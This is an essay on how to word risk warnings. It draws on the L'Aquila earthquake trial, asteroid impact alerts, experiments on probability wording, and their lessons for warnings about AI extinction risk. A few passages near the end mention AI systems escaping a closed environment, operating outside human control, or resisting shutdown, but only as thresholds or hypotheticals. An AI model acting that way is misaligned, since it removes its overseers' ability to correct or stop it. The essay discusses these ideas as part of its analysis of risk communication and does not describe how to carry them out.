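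It is less certain that such forecasts save lives. Jordan and colleagues admit that nobody had convincingly shown that short-term forecasts protect people better than long-term hazard maps alone. They think the most effective measures are strict building codes and strengthening old buildings. Italian scientists had built an official forecasting system by 2014, but Mizrahi noted in a 2024 review that current models still cannot forecast large earthquakes with high probability. Forecasts are also hard to check because large earthquakes are rare. Publishing forecasts still seems better than silence, provided officials also tell people what to do.

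### Seven convictions

In June 2010, prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. More than 5,000 scientists signed an open letter in their defence. The American Association for the Advancement of Science called it "unfair and naive" to charge them with failing to alert the population to an impending earthquake.

The prosecutor, Fabio Picuti, accused the seven defendants of giving the public "incomplete, imprecise, and contradictory information" and of neglecting their legal duty to assess the risk. He did not charge them with failing to predict the earthquake. "I know they can't predict earthquakes," he told Hall. Alexander, a disaster researcher who knew all seven, argues that the court tried them as public officials, not as scientists. He also criticizes scientists abroad for judging the case on second-hand reports, which they would never do with their own data.

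On 22 October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven. He sentenced each to six years in prison, barred them permanently from public office and ordered them to pay roughly $10.2 million in damages, according to Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists’ Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014). In about 950 pages of reasons, Billi wrote that "science" was not on trial and called the experts' advice "vague, generic and ineffective", as Research Professional News' *Science not on trial, says L’Aquila judge* (2013) reports. He accepted that they could not have foreseen the earthquake, but thought they could have assessed the harm it would do. The prosecution pointed out that one defendant, Franco Barberi, had led a 1999 survey that found more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse.

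To convict the experts of manslaughter, Billi also had to link their words to particular deaths. Relatives testified about what each victim had done after earlier tremors, whether they had heard the commission's conclusions, and how they behaved afterwards. Scotti explains that the judge did not hold the defendants responsible for deaths where he found no such link. One elderly woman used to sleep near her door so she could get out quickly, but her roof fell too suddenly for any advice to have saved her.

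On 10 November 2014 three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Only in his case did the judges find proof of a link between an expert's words and victims' actions, according to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*. Residents outside the court shouted "shame". Italy's highest court upheld the six acquittals on 20 November 2015. De Bernardinis's conviction also stood, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

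### Who should answer for reassurance

The case concerned how the defendants had assessed and communicated the risk, so the scientists who protested that the court was punishing failed prediction were mostly wrong about the charge. Jordan and Mutter had better objections. Jordan understood the charge but still saw no merit in prosecuting people who had acted in good faith under chaotic conditions. Mutter refused to sign the open letter because he thought the defendants had given bad advice, but he wanted them fined or censured, not jailed.

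The final result seems about right as a matter of criminal law. Boschi's statement in the meeting was accurate, and he says he did not know about the press conference until he was back in Rome. It would be harsh to imprison him for what a colleague told a television reporter.

The acquittals do not mean the commission served the public well. It issued none of its usual formal statements after the meeting, so residents heard mainly from De Bernardinis and others who spoke to the press. Scientists had quickly corrected Giuliani's alarming claims in public, but before the earthquake none of the six seems to have publicly corrected the reassuring claim about energy.

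Criminal penalties are a poor way to fix this imbalance, because Italian officials can also get into legal trouble for warning. In 1985 Giuseppe Zamberletti, then head of civil protection, ordered people out of several Tuscan villages after an earthquake swarm. No large earthquake came, and he faced an investigation for causing panic. An expert who fears prosecution for either mistake has a strong reason to say nothing. Boschi told Hall that "scientists have to shut up" and that he no longer answered journalists' questions.

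The members of the Major Risks Commission resigned in protest at the 2012 verdict but returned within days because another earthquake swarm was shaking the Pollino mountains in southern Italy. Alexander, who had criticized scientists' response to the trial, called the information that the commission and the department gave Pollino residents "absolutely exemplary".

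## Asteroid alerts: publishing small probabilities

Astronomers already publish the chance of an asteroid impact while it is still very small and update it as they learn more, which is the approach Jordan and colleagues recommended for earthquakes. Astronomers developed this procedure after a false alarm in March 1998 that lasted about a day and made headlines around the world.

### The asteroid of March 1998

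In December 1997 an astronomer in Arizona discovered 1997 XF11, an asteroid about a mile wide. Brian Marsden directed the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which collects asteroid observations from around the world. On 11 March 1998 he announced that the asteroid would pass about 46,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre in October 2028, and that it was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon. In a note for journalists he added that a collision was "not entirely out of the question".

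The planetary scientist Clark Chapman reconstructed what happened next in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1999). Marsden had not checked his result with anyone outside his office. Other astronomers used his announcement to work out a chance of at least 1 in 1,000 that an object large enough to threaten civilization would hit the Earth in thirty years. The asteroid's possible positions formed a strip more than a thousand times longer than it was wide, and the strip missed the Earth, but these astronomers had assumed a circle around the predicted point. By that evening Paul Chodas and Don Yeomans of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had calculated that the chance was effectively zero. Two colleagues asked Marsden to publish a correction, but he refused.

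The next day a JPL team found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which extended the data from three months to eight years. The *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!" after both groups calculated from the longer record that it would miss Earth by about 960,000 kilometres.

Yeomans and Chodas pointed out in JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) that they had ruled out an impact before anyone found the old photographs, which many reports credited with ending the scare. So Marsden's warning was a mistake when he gave it, rather than a reasonable warning that later evidence overturned.

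Marsden defended the announcement in *1997 XF11* (1999) as "science working at its best", because his request for old images had led astronomers to find them quickly. He also calculated that the original data had allowed a collision in 2037 or 2040, with a chance of up to about 1 in 100,000, and Chodas agreed with that figure. But an undiscovered asteroid of that size has roughly the same chance of hitting the Earth in any given year, and a risk in 2037 or 2040 does not support a warning about 2028. Since 2028 was thirty years away, Marsden had time to telephone a few observers before making the announcement.

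Chapman also criticized Yeomans for telling colleagues "that's zero folks". The JPL calculation had given a probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but that evening a faulty plotting program had confused the two men about which way the strip lay. Chapman argued that researchers should not insist on odds smaller than about one in a billion, because the chance of a human or computer error is far larger. Ord and colleagues later made the same argument about particle colliders.

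### Who should check first

Within a week NASA asked asteroid researchers to confer before raising another alarm. Marsden objected that asteroids were an international concern, not just NASA's. In Columbia University's *Run for your lives! (Uh, never mind.)*, Benny Peiser, an anthropologist who ran an online forum on the subject, says of false alarms that "the more it happens in the public, the better". Chapman replied that scientists routinely check each other's work before publishing and that this is not secrecy.

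Caution also went wrong in 1999. Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa found that another large asteroid, 1999 AN10, had about a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. He gave colleagues two weeks to check the calculation, then put the paper on his website without publicity. Peiser found it and alleged a "cover-up", and newspapers around the world reported the story.

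*Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System* (Rayl, 2005) reports that members of an International Astronomical Union working group eventually concluded that astronomers should publish what they know after at least a few days of checking and further observation. Marsden's critics had also wanted him to release observations promptly instead of holding them back for a month, as he usually did. If everyone has the data, independent groups can check a result without one office controlling it.

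### The Torino scale

Astronomers meeting in Turin in June 1999 adopted a scale that Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed to explain such findings to the public. The *Torino scale* combines the probability of a collision with the energy it would release. NASA's *The Torino Scale* gives the current definitions, which are roughly these:

| Level | Chance of a collision | Possible damage |
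|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter | Little or none |
| 1 | Extremely unlikely | A routine discovery |
| 2 | Very unlikely | A somewhat close pass |
| 3 | 1% or more | Local destruction |
| 4 | 1% or more | Regional devastation |
| 5 | Serious but uncertain | Regional devastation |
| 6–7 | Serious but uncertain | Global catastrophe |
| 8, 9, 10 | Certain | Local, regional, global |

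To rate an asteroid, astronomers first estimate its energy from its size and speed. Doubling the diameter makes it eight times as heavy and so gives it eight times the energy. They then compare the probability with a threshold that falls as the energy rises. If E is the energy in megatons of TNT and is at least 1, level 1 begins at a probability of about

p = 0.00215 / E^(2/3).

The first threshold is a probability of about 1 in 2,000 at 10 megatons, roughly the energy of a rocky asteroid 60 metres across, and one in a million at 100,000 megatons. The second threshold is 1% at every size. A 10-megaton asteroid whose impact probability passes 1% goes from level 1 to level 3, because level 2 is only for larger objects.

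The first version of the scale alarmed people more than Binzel had intended. It described level 1 as "events meriting careful monitoring", by which astronomers meant someone should keep tracking the object. Binzel told Rayl that the public took the phrase to mean scientists were worried and were trying to find out "if we're going to die". In 2005 astronomers publicized a new wording. Level 1 became "a routine discovery", and levels 2 to 4 changed from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers". They added that new observations would most likely return an object to level 0. MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* quotes Binzel as saying the calculations were "still exactly the same".

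The new wording is more reassuring and, for most asteroids, more accurate. In December 2004 the asteroid now called Apophis reached level 4, the highest rating so far, with a nearly 3% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029, but further tracking ruled that out. However, level 3 covers every probability from 1% to 99% for a 10-megaton object, so even if such an asteroid had a 90% chance of hitting, the official text would still say that new observations would "most likely" rule out an impact. People therefore need to see the probability as well as the level.

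### 2024 YR4

By 2024 astronomers also had rules for deciding whom to tell. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which NASA coordinates, issues a warning through the United Nations when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. A group of space agencies considers planning a mission to deflect an asteroid if it is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth within 50 years.

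A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed the Earth. It was about 60 metres wide, three times the diameter of the object that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,500 people. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) describes it as the most significant impact threat in almost two decades. The estimated chance of a collision on 22 December 2032 changed as follows, according to Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, a review for NASA, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025):

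| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth |
|---|---|
| Soon after discovery | 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 20 February | Below 1% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

On 29 January IAWN sent the United Nations its first warning outside an exercise. A few days later, its steering committee agreed to send another if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in about April. The space agencies decided it was too early to recommend a mission, since they could wait until the asteroid faded and lose little time. They used a threshold as a reason to meet and consider the evidence, without committing to an expensive response. Officials had no such intermediate step in 1976, when they tied the decision to make a swine flu vaccine to the decision to give it to everyone.

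### Why the chance rose before it fell

The probability rose because astronomers were learning more about where the asteroid would be. Suppose they know only that it will pass somewhere within a band 1,000,000 kilometres long, with every point equally likely, and that the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies inside the band. The chance of a collision is then 13,000/1,000,000, or 1.3%.

Suppose new observations halve the band. The Earth has an even chance of lying outside the remaining half, which would reduce the probability to zero. If it lies inside, it takes up twice as large a share of the band, and the probability doubles to 2.6%. The average of zero and 2.6% is 1.3%, so the rise doesn't mean the first estimate was too low. If the Earth is still inside after two more halvings, the probability reaches 10.4%, but the asteroid will probably still miss.

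In this simple model, the first impact probability for 2024 YR4 corresponds to a band about 26 million kilometres long, and the peak probability corresponds to one about 420,000 kilometres long. In reality, the asteroid was more likely to pass near the middle of the band than near its ends, so the impact probability fell over several days instead of dropping to zero at once.

Astronomers expected this pattern. In mid-January Davide Farnocchia of JPL told NASA that the chance of impact would probably rise to 1% by late February or early March. Borzych reports that on 22 January Chodas thought it might reach 4–5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero".

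The Moon still lay inside the shrinking band, and in 2025 NASA raised the chance of a lunar impact in 2032 to 4.3%. Such an impact would not threaten people on the ground, but debris might damage satellites. In February 2026 astronomers observed the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) reported in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* that the new observations had reduced the uncertainty more than thirtyfold. They predicted that the asteroid would pass 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, give or take 800. They also ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next hundred years, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026).

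### How the media and the public responded

The 1998 asteroid scare did little harm. Governments spent nothing on preparations, and the public did not seem terrified. When the *New York Post* asked nine people what they would do if the asteroid were due the next day, six said they would get drunk. The scare mainly hurt astronomers' credibility, and headline writers mocked their arithmetic.

Coverage of 2024 YR4 was also heavy. Borzych found more than 75 news reports in about four weeks, and NASA's posts on X each drew hundreds of thousands of views. NASA made few statements at first, to avoid "overdramatizing" a risk that would probably disappear. The European Space Agency advised its partners to share the known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of an impact meant a 99% chance of a miss. Story and view counts don't show what readers understood, and a review written for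 NASA is not an independent assessment of NASA's communication. But the agencies did not have to withdraw a faulty calculation or argue in public about who was right.

They were less consistent about maps. A NASA official asked other organizations not to publish the asteroid's possible impact path, because any estimate would contain large errors and the chance of an impact would probably soon fall. Yet IAWN's first warning, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), named a broad "impact risk corridor" including northern South America and Africa. People living there had a reasonable interest in knowing, and the warning also gave the 1.3% probability they needed to interpret it.

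So far the procedure has been used only for asteroids that turned out to be harmless. Nobody knows how people would react if a probability kept rising past 10%. Alerts will also become more common, because astronomers using two new observatories should find about ten times as many near-Earth objects as they do now. The public may then learn to respond calmly to small probabilities, or may start to ignore them.

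### What AI could borrow

Companies and governments could agree in advance on which findings about an AI system they must report, and to whom. A threshold based on the probability of catastrophe would be hard to apply because experts disagree so widely about it. Companies and governments could instead use a testable threshold, such as whether a model can escape from a closed environment. They could also say beforehand that they expect to revise their estimates and what evidence would change them, so that a later reduction would not look like an admission of error. They could publish through one shared body without hiding disagreement. When the risk from the asteroid 2024 YR4 peaked, three centres independently put it at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%.

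Those figures were close because all three teams applied the same well-tested laws of motion to largely the same observations. A p(doom) has no such model behind it, and nobody can say which measurement would double a person's estimate or reduce it to zero. Unlike an asteroid's course, the danger from AI can also change in response to a warning, because it depends on what developers do next.

Astronomers took about two months to settle whether 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth. Asteroids reach level 1 on the Torino scale two or three times a year and usually drop back to 0 soon after, so astronomers can reasonably tell the public that new observations will probably rule out an impact. AI researchers have no similar record of settled cases, so the same reassurance in a warning about AI would be unfounded.

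Finally, AI companies profit from the technology whose risks they describe. Astronomers have no comparable product to sell, though they do have interests of their own, and some observers praised Marsden's announcement because the publicity might bring them funding. But anyone with a good enough telescope can check where an asteroid is, while a shared warning body for AI would need the companies' cooperation, or a law, to examine unreleased models.

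## What experiments show about wording a warning

Astronomers reworded the Torino scale after the first version alarmed people. Psychologists can look for such problems earlier by showing different wordings of the same warning to randomly chosen groups and comparing what each group believes or does. Most of these experiments concern climate, weather, health or economic statistics, and only a few AI.

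### Words or numbers?

Many agencies describe probabilities in fixed phrases. In the IPCC's climate reports, "very unlikely" means a chance below 10% and "unlikely" a chance below 33%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois what probabilities such phrases were meant to convey in 13 sentences based on the 2007 report. Some volunteers saw only the phrases, some could also open a table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase. The median reading of "very unlikely" was 33% when the sentence contained no numbers and 17% when it did, still above the 10% limit.

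*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later survey that collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the phrases as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting a numerical range beside the phrase helped again, and Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that it doubled the share of correct interpretations for the most extreme phrases. Learning the official definitions would not fully solve the problem, because agencies define the same word differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC but 60–90% to NATO.

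Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several ways of showing readers the numbers that a probability phrase stands for. They gave 924 people statements from American intelligence reports and measured how far each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official range. The overlap averaged 32% without numbers and 66% with numbers in brackets after the phrase. Readers who had to click on a link or hover over the phrase to see the numbers did only slightly better than those who had none. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* cites another experiment, with 1,202 people, in which numerical ranges worked better than phrases alone, whether or not the phrase appeared beside them.

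Part of this improvement requires little understanding, because a reader who sees "(5–20%)" can copy the figures into the answer box. These results show that people notice the number, but not that they know how worried to be. None of these experiments tested whether people can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one, a difference that may determine whether a precaution is worthwhile.

"Unlikely" can also mislead in the opposite direction. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, describes a task in which people see a chart of how far floodwater might spread and then complete the sentence "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tend to choose a distance beyond any on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". An expert who calls a 5% risk "very unlikely" therefore cannot know whether listeners will take it to mean a one-in-three chance or no chance.

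Jenkins and her co-authors mainly wanted to know what happens to experts' reputations when an unlikely event occurs. In their first experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast of whether lava would reach a certain distance. Depending on the group, the volcanologist described this as "unlikely", gave it a "20% likelihood", or used both, in either order. Everyone then learned that the lava had gone that far. The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, but lost most with "unlikely" alone and least with the number alone. The number helped less when the word came before it. In a second experiment, on floods and forest fires, a range of 10–30% protected the expert about as well as a flat 20%.

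Giving a number protected the forecaster's reputation, which makes it useful advice for anyone who has to reassure the public. Officials in L'Aquila would have been easier to defend if they had given a small probability instead of promising safety. But using a number made no difference to whether people wanted to evacuate a city near a volcano, and it had no consistent effect on how much they would pay for insurance.

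### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experts often fear that admitting how little they know will make people stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a short text containing a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. One group saw only the estimate, 1,484,000. Another also saw a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

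The vague sentence lowered trust more than the range did. Across the four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the vague sentence by 0.55, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The range hardly changed trust in the people behind the number (0.03), and the vague sentence lowered it slightly (0.21). Even a very wide range, which put the fall in unemployment between 17,000 and 215,000, did not significantly reduce trust when the best estimate appeared beside it.

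In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article that gave an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" made readers see the figure as less certain but did not measurably reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

A warning concerns the future, so Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a forecast as well as current statistics in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In May 2020 they told British participants that about 591 people a day would die of COVID-19 in the coming week, and gave some of them the range, 371 to 1,081. Including the range did not significantly lower trust in the forecast or the forecasters. In a larger experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, adding a range to a current hospitalization rate lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points on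 a seven-point scale.

Other researchers have found larger losses of trust. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single figure. Even when the average effect is small, a minority can react badly. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several earlier studies, 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

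On balance, the evidence favors giving a range. This evidence is weaker for AI, because a range for unemployment reflects the limits of a survey, while a range for p(doom) mostly reflects disagreement among experts who have no agreed method. None of these experiments tested how people respond when they are told that experts disagree this sharply.

### Do false alarms reduce response?

The fear of crying wolf made NASA more cautious after its Arctic ozone warning, and it seems to have kept some experts quiet in early 2020. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used a game to test whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings. Each night participants saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice, then decided whether to pay for salt on a town's roads or risk a much larger penalty if the roads froze. The researchers varied how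 often the advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, the study of 354 people found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect, in which more false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice.

Giving the probability helped, and an earlier experiment with the same task suggests why. When forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature, with or without advice, salted the roads less often, even though the chance of ice had risen. People who also saw the probability of freezing salted more often. They apparently understood that a mild night was the more likely outcome after a 30% forecast, so they didn't see it as a mistake.

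In the same experiment, salt cost a sixth as much as the penalty, so by the C/L rule it was worth buying whenever the chance of ice exceeded about 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, people who knew the probability took less precaution than people who saw only the temperature. Hardly anyone worked out the threshold, and 20% probably sounded low enough to gamble on. Publishing a small probability, even an accurate one, can lead to bad decisions if people are not also told what is at stake and what the precaution costs.

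People who saw only a temperature and an instruction to salt the roads did no better than people without the instruction. Economists who ran a similar game found that combining a recommendation with the probability gave people most of the benefit of both.

Evidence from real disasters on the effects of false alarms is mixed. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter published a study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more where the local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher than they did in otherwise similar cases elsewhere. But in 2019, JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false-alarm rate in people's counties did not predict whether they took shelter. About three quarters of tornado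 warnings there were false alarms, and people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

Deaths are better evidence than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and Simmons and Sutter could not adjust for all of them. False alarms probably do some harm, though less than officials fear.

The C/L rule can include this harm. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100, so it is worth taking when the risk is above 1%. Suppose also that a false alarm makes 2% of people ignore the next warning, and that the next danger has a 5% chance of causing the same loss. The false alarm then adds an expected cost of 0.02 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.1, which raises the threshold to only about 1.1%. To double the threshold, a false alarm would have to make 20% of people ignore the next warning. If the harm is moderate, it is a reason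 to word a warning carefully but rarely a reason to withhold one.

Wording matters especially for predictions with a deadline. If people are still alive in 2031, many will remember Jacob Coxon's warning about this decade as a failed prediction. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance expects to look wrong nine times out of ten and can say so in advance.

### Fear and something to do

A *fear appeal* is a message meant to change what people do by describing a danger to them. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 248 independent samples, with about 27,000 people in all. On average, fear appeals changed attitudes, intentions or behavior by 0.29 standard deviations, which means that about 61% of people who saw the frightening message scored above the comparison group's average. The effect was larger when the message described the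 danger as severe and the audience as vulnerable to it, and also when it told people that they could do something effective. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired.

Some psychologists think a warning must include an effective action to work. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues argued in 2013 that many studies were too weak to test this theory. In the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and then measured behavior, the threat changed behavior only if people felt able to respond. Tannenbaum's larger sample suggests that fear has some effect even when a warning offers no such action. But much of that sample comes from studies of attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behavior. Both analyses support including an action.

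Most research on fear appeals concerns precautions a person can take alone, such as having a cancer test or giving up smoking. No one can do the same against superintelligence. A voter can write to a politician, but one letter has little effect, and a warning that suggested otherwise would be hype. Legislators, officials and AI developers can do more, so the findings may apply better to warnings addressed to them, though experimenters have seldom studied such audiences.

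### Tests of AI messages

Critics of extinction warnings say these distract people from harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. All but a control group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, current harms or benefits. Everyone then rated various outcomes.

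People who had read about extinction rated AI's ability to cause catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale, but they still worried more about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about catastrophe. One result, from the second experiment, suggested that extinction headlines distract people from present harms. The headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, although this narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for running many tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant, and the margin of error implies that any true fall was probably smaller than 0.2 points.

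This is good evidence that reading a few headlines does not crowd out people's other worries about AI. It does not show what happens to budgets or laws, because Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislators or regulators, who have limited time and money. They also measured opinions right after people read the headlines, so they could not measure the effect of years of coverage.

The other test took place at a public lecture at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

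About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. Those who had heard little about the subject changed their answers most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

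People who choose to attend an evening talk about extinction are not typical. Before this one began, 93% of the audience already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The study had no control group, and some people may have given higher answers because they had just listened to the speaker. The results suggest that a live argument can change newcomers' estimates, but not that the new estimates are more accurate. The study also tested only one presentation, so it cannot show which wording works best.

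### How the International AI Safety Report words disagreement

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report as a rough equivalent of the IPCC's reports. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. The second edition, published in February 2026, defines "loss of control" as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. It describes the systems of the time as lacking the abilities this would require but improving in relevant areas, and experts as disagreeing widely about how likely it was. According to the first edition, published in January 2025, some experts thought active loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought its severity justified attention.

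This wording avoids two mistakes that experts made about earlier dangers. It separates the current risk from what might come later, which many experts failed to do in early 2020. It also includes the worst outcome despite the lack of a trusted model for it, whereas the IPCC left accelerating ice flow out of its headline range for sea level.

But they did not say what "implausible", "modest" and "likely" meant as numbers, perhaps because any single figure would misrepresent such a divided group. If people read "very unlikely" as anything from zero to a third, one minister could take "a modest likelihood" to mean 1% and another 30%. The swine flu advisers of 1976 left the same ambiguity. A published poll of the contributors could instead show how many put the chance below 1%, between 1% and 10%, and above 10%, so that readers would see the disagreement without mistaking the results for a measurement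 of the risk.

### Rewriting "over 10% within the next decade"

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger estimated the chance that AI kills all humans at "over 10%". His estimate had a number and a deadline, which makes it better than most warnings. But "over 10%" could mean 11% or 90%, and a listener cannot tell what it assumes about regulation. Suppose the risk is 15% if governments do not restrict AI development and 1% if they do, and there is a 70% chance that they do not. The overall risk is then 0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 1%, or about 11%. Someone with these views could truthfully say "15%" if they were assuming no restrictions, or "11%" if they were allowing for both possibilities.

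A fuller version might read as follows. The upper limit, assumption and proposed law are invented examples, because only Hubinger could supply the real ones.

> Although it will probably not happen, I think there is a 10–20% chance that AI will kill everyone by September 2036. That assumes companies keep building more capable systems without new legal limits. The figure is my own judgment from working on these systems, not a result from past cases or a tested model. Other researchers disagree. In a 2023 survey that set no deadline, at least half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5% or less. I would lower my estimate if researchers had a reliable way to check what a model is trying to do, and it kept working on stronger models. I would raise it if developers lost control of a model and could not shut it down. Governments should require independent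 safety tests before a company trains a more powerful system.

Experiments support some parts of this statement better than others:

| Part of the statement | Support |
|---|---|
| A number instead of "unlikely" | Strong for conveying the intended probability, though little tested below 5% |
| A range instead of one figure | Good for statistics and short-term forecasts, untested for personal estimates like this one |
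| An action | Good for health messages, weaker for political ones |
| A precise outcome | Some: Budescu and colleagues found that vague events changed how people read the same phrase |
| The improbability in a subordinate clause | Mostly Peter Sandman's experience as a consultant |
| Assumptions, basis and what would change the estimate | Judgment, and astronomers' practice with asteroids |
| Other experts' views | Judgment: honesty requires it, but it may reduce trust |

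The comparison "10–20% against 5%" slightly understates how far Hubinger's estimate is from the typical survey answer. The survey question covered a wider outcome and had no deadline, so the same researchers should have given an even lower probability to everyone's death by 2036. Hubinger could fix this by citing a survey that used his exact question, if there were one.

The rewritten statement is also more than a hundred words longer than the original, and a news report would probably quote only its first sentence. That sentence therefore has to give the outcome, the number and the deadline, and say that the speaker does not expect it to happen. Researchers could test whether this is enough by showing randomly chosen people the original, the first sentence of the rewrite or the full rewrite, and asking each group what probability the speaker meant, how far they trusted the speaker and whether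 they would support the proposed law.
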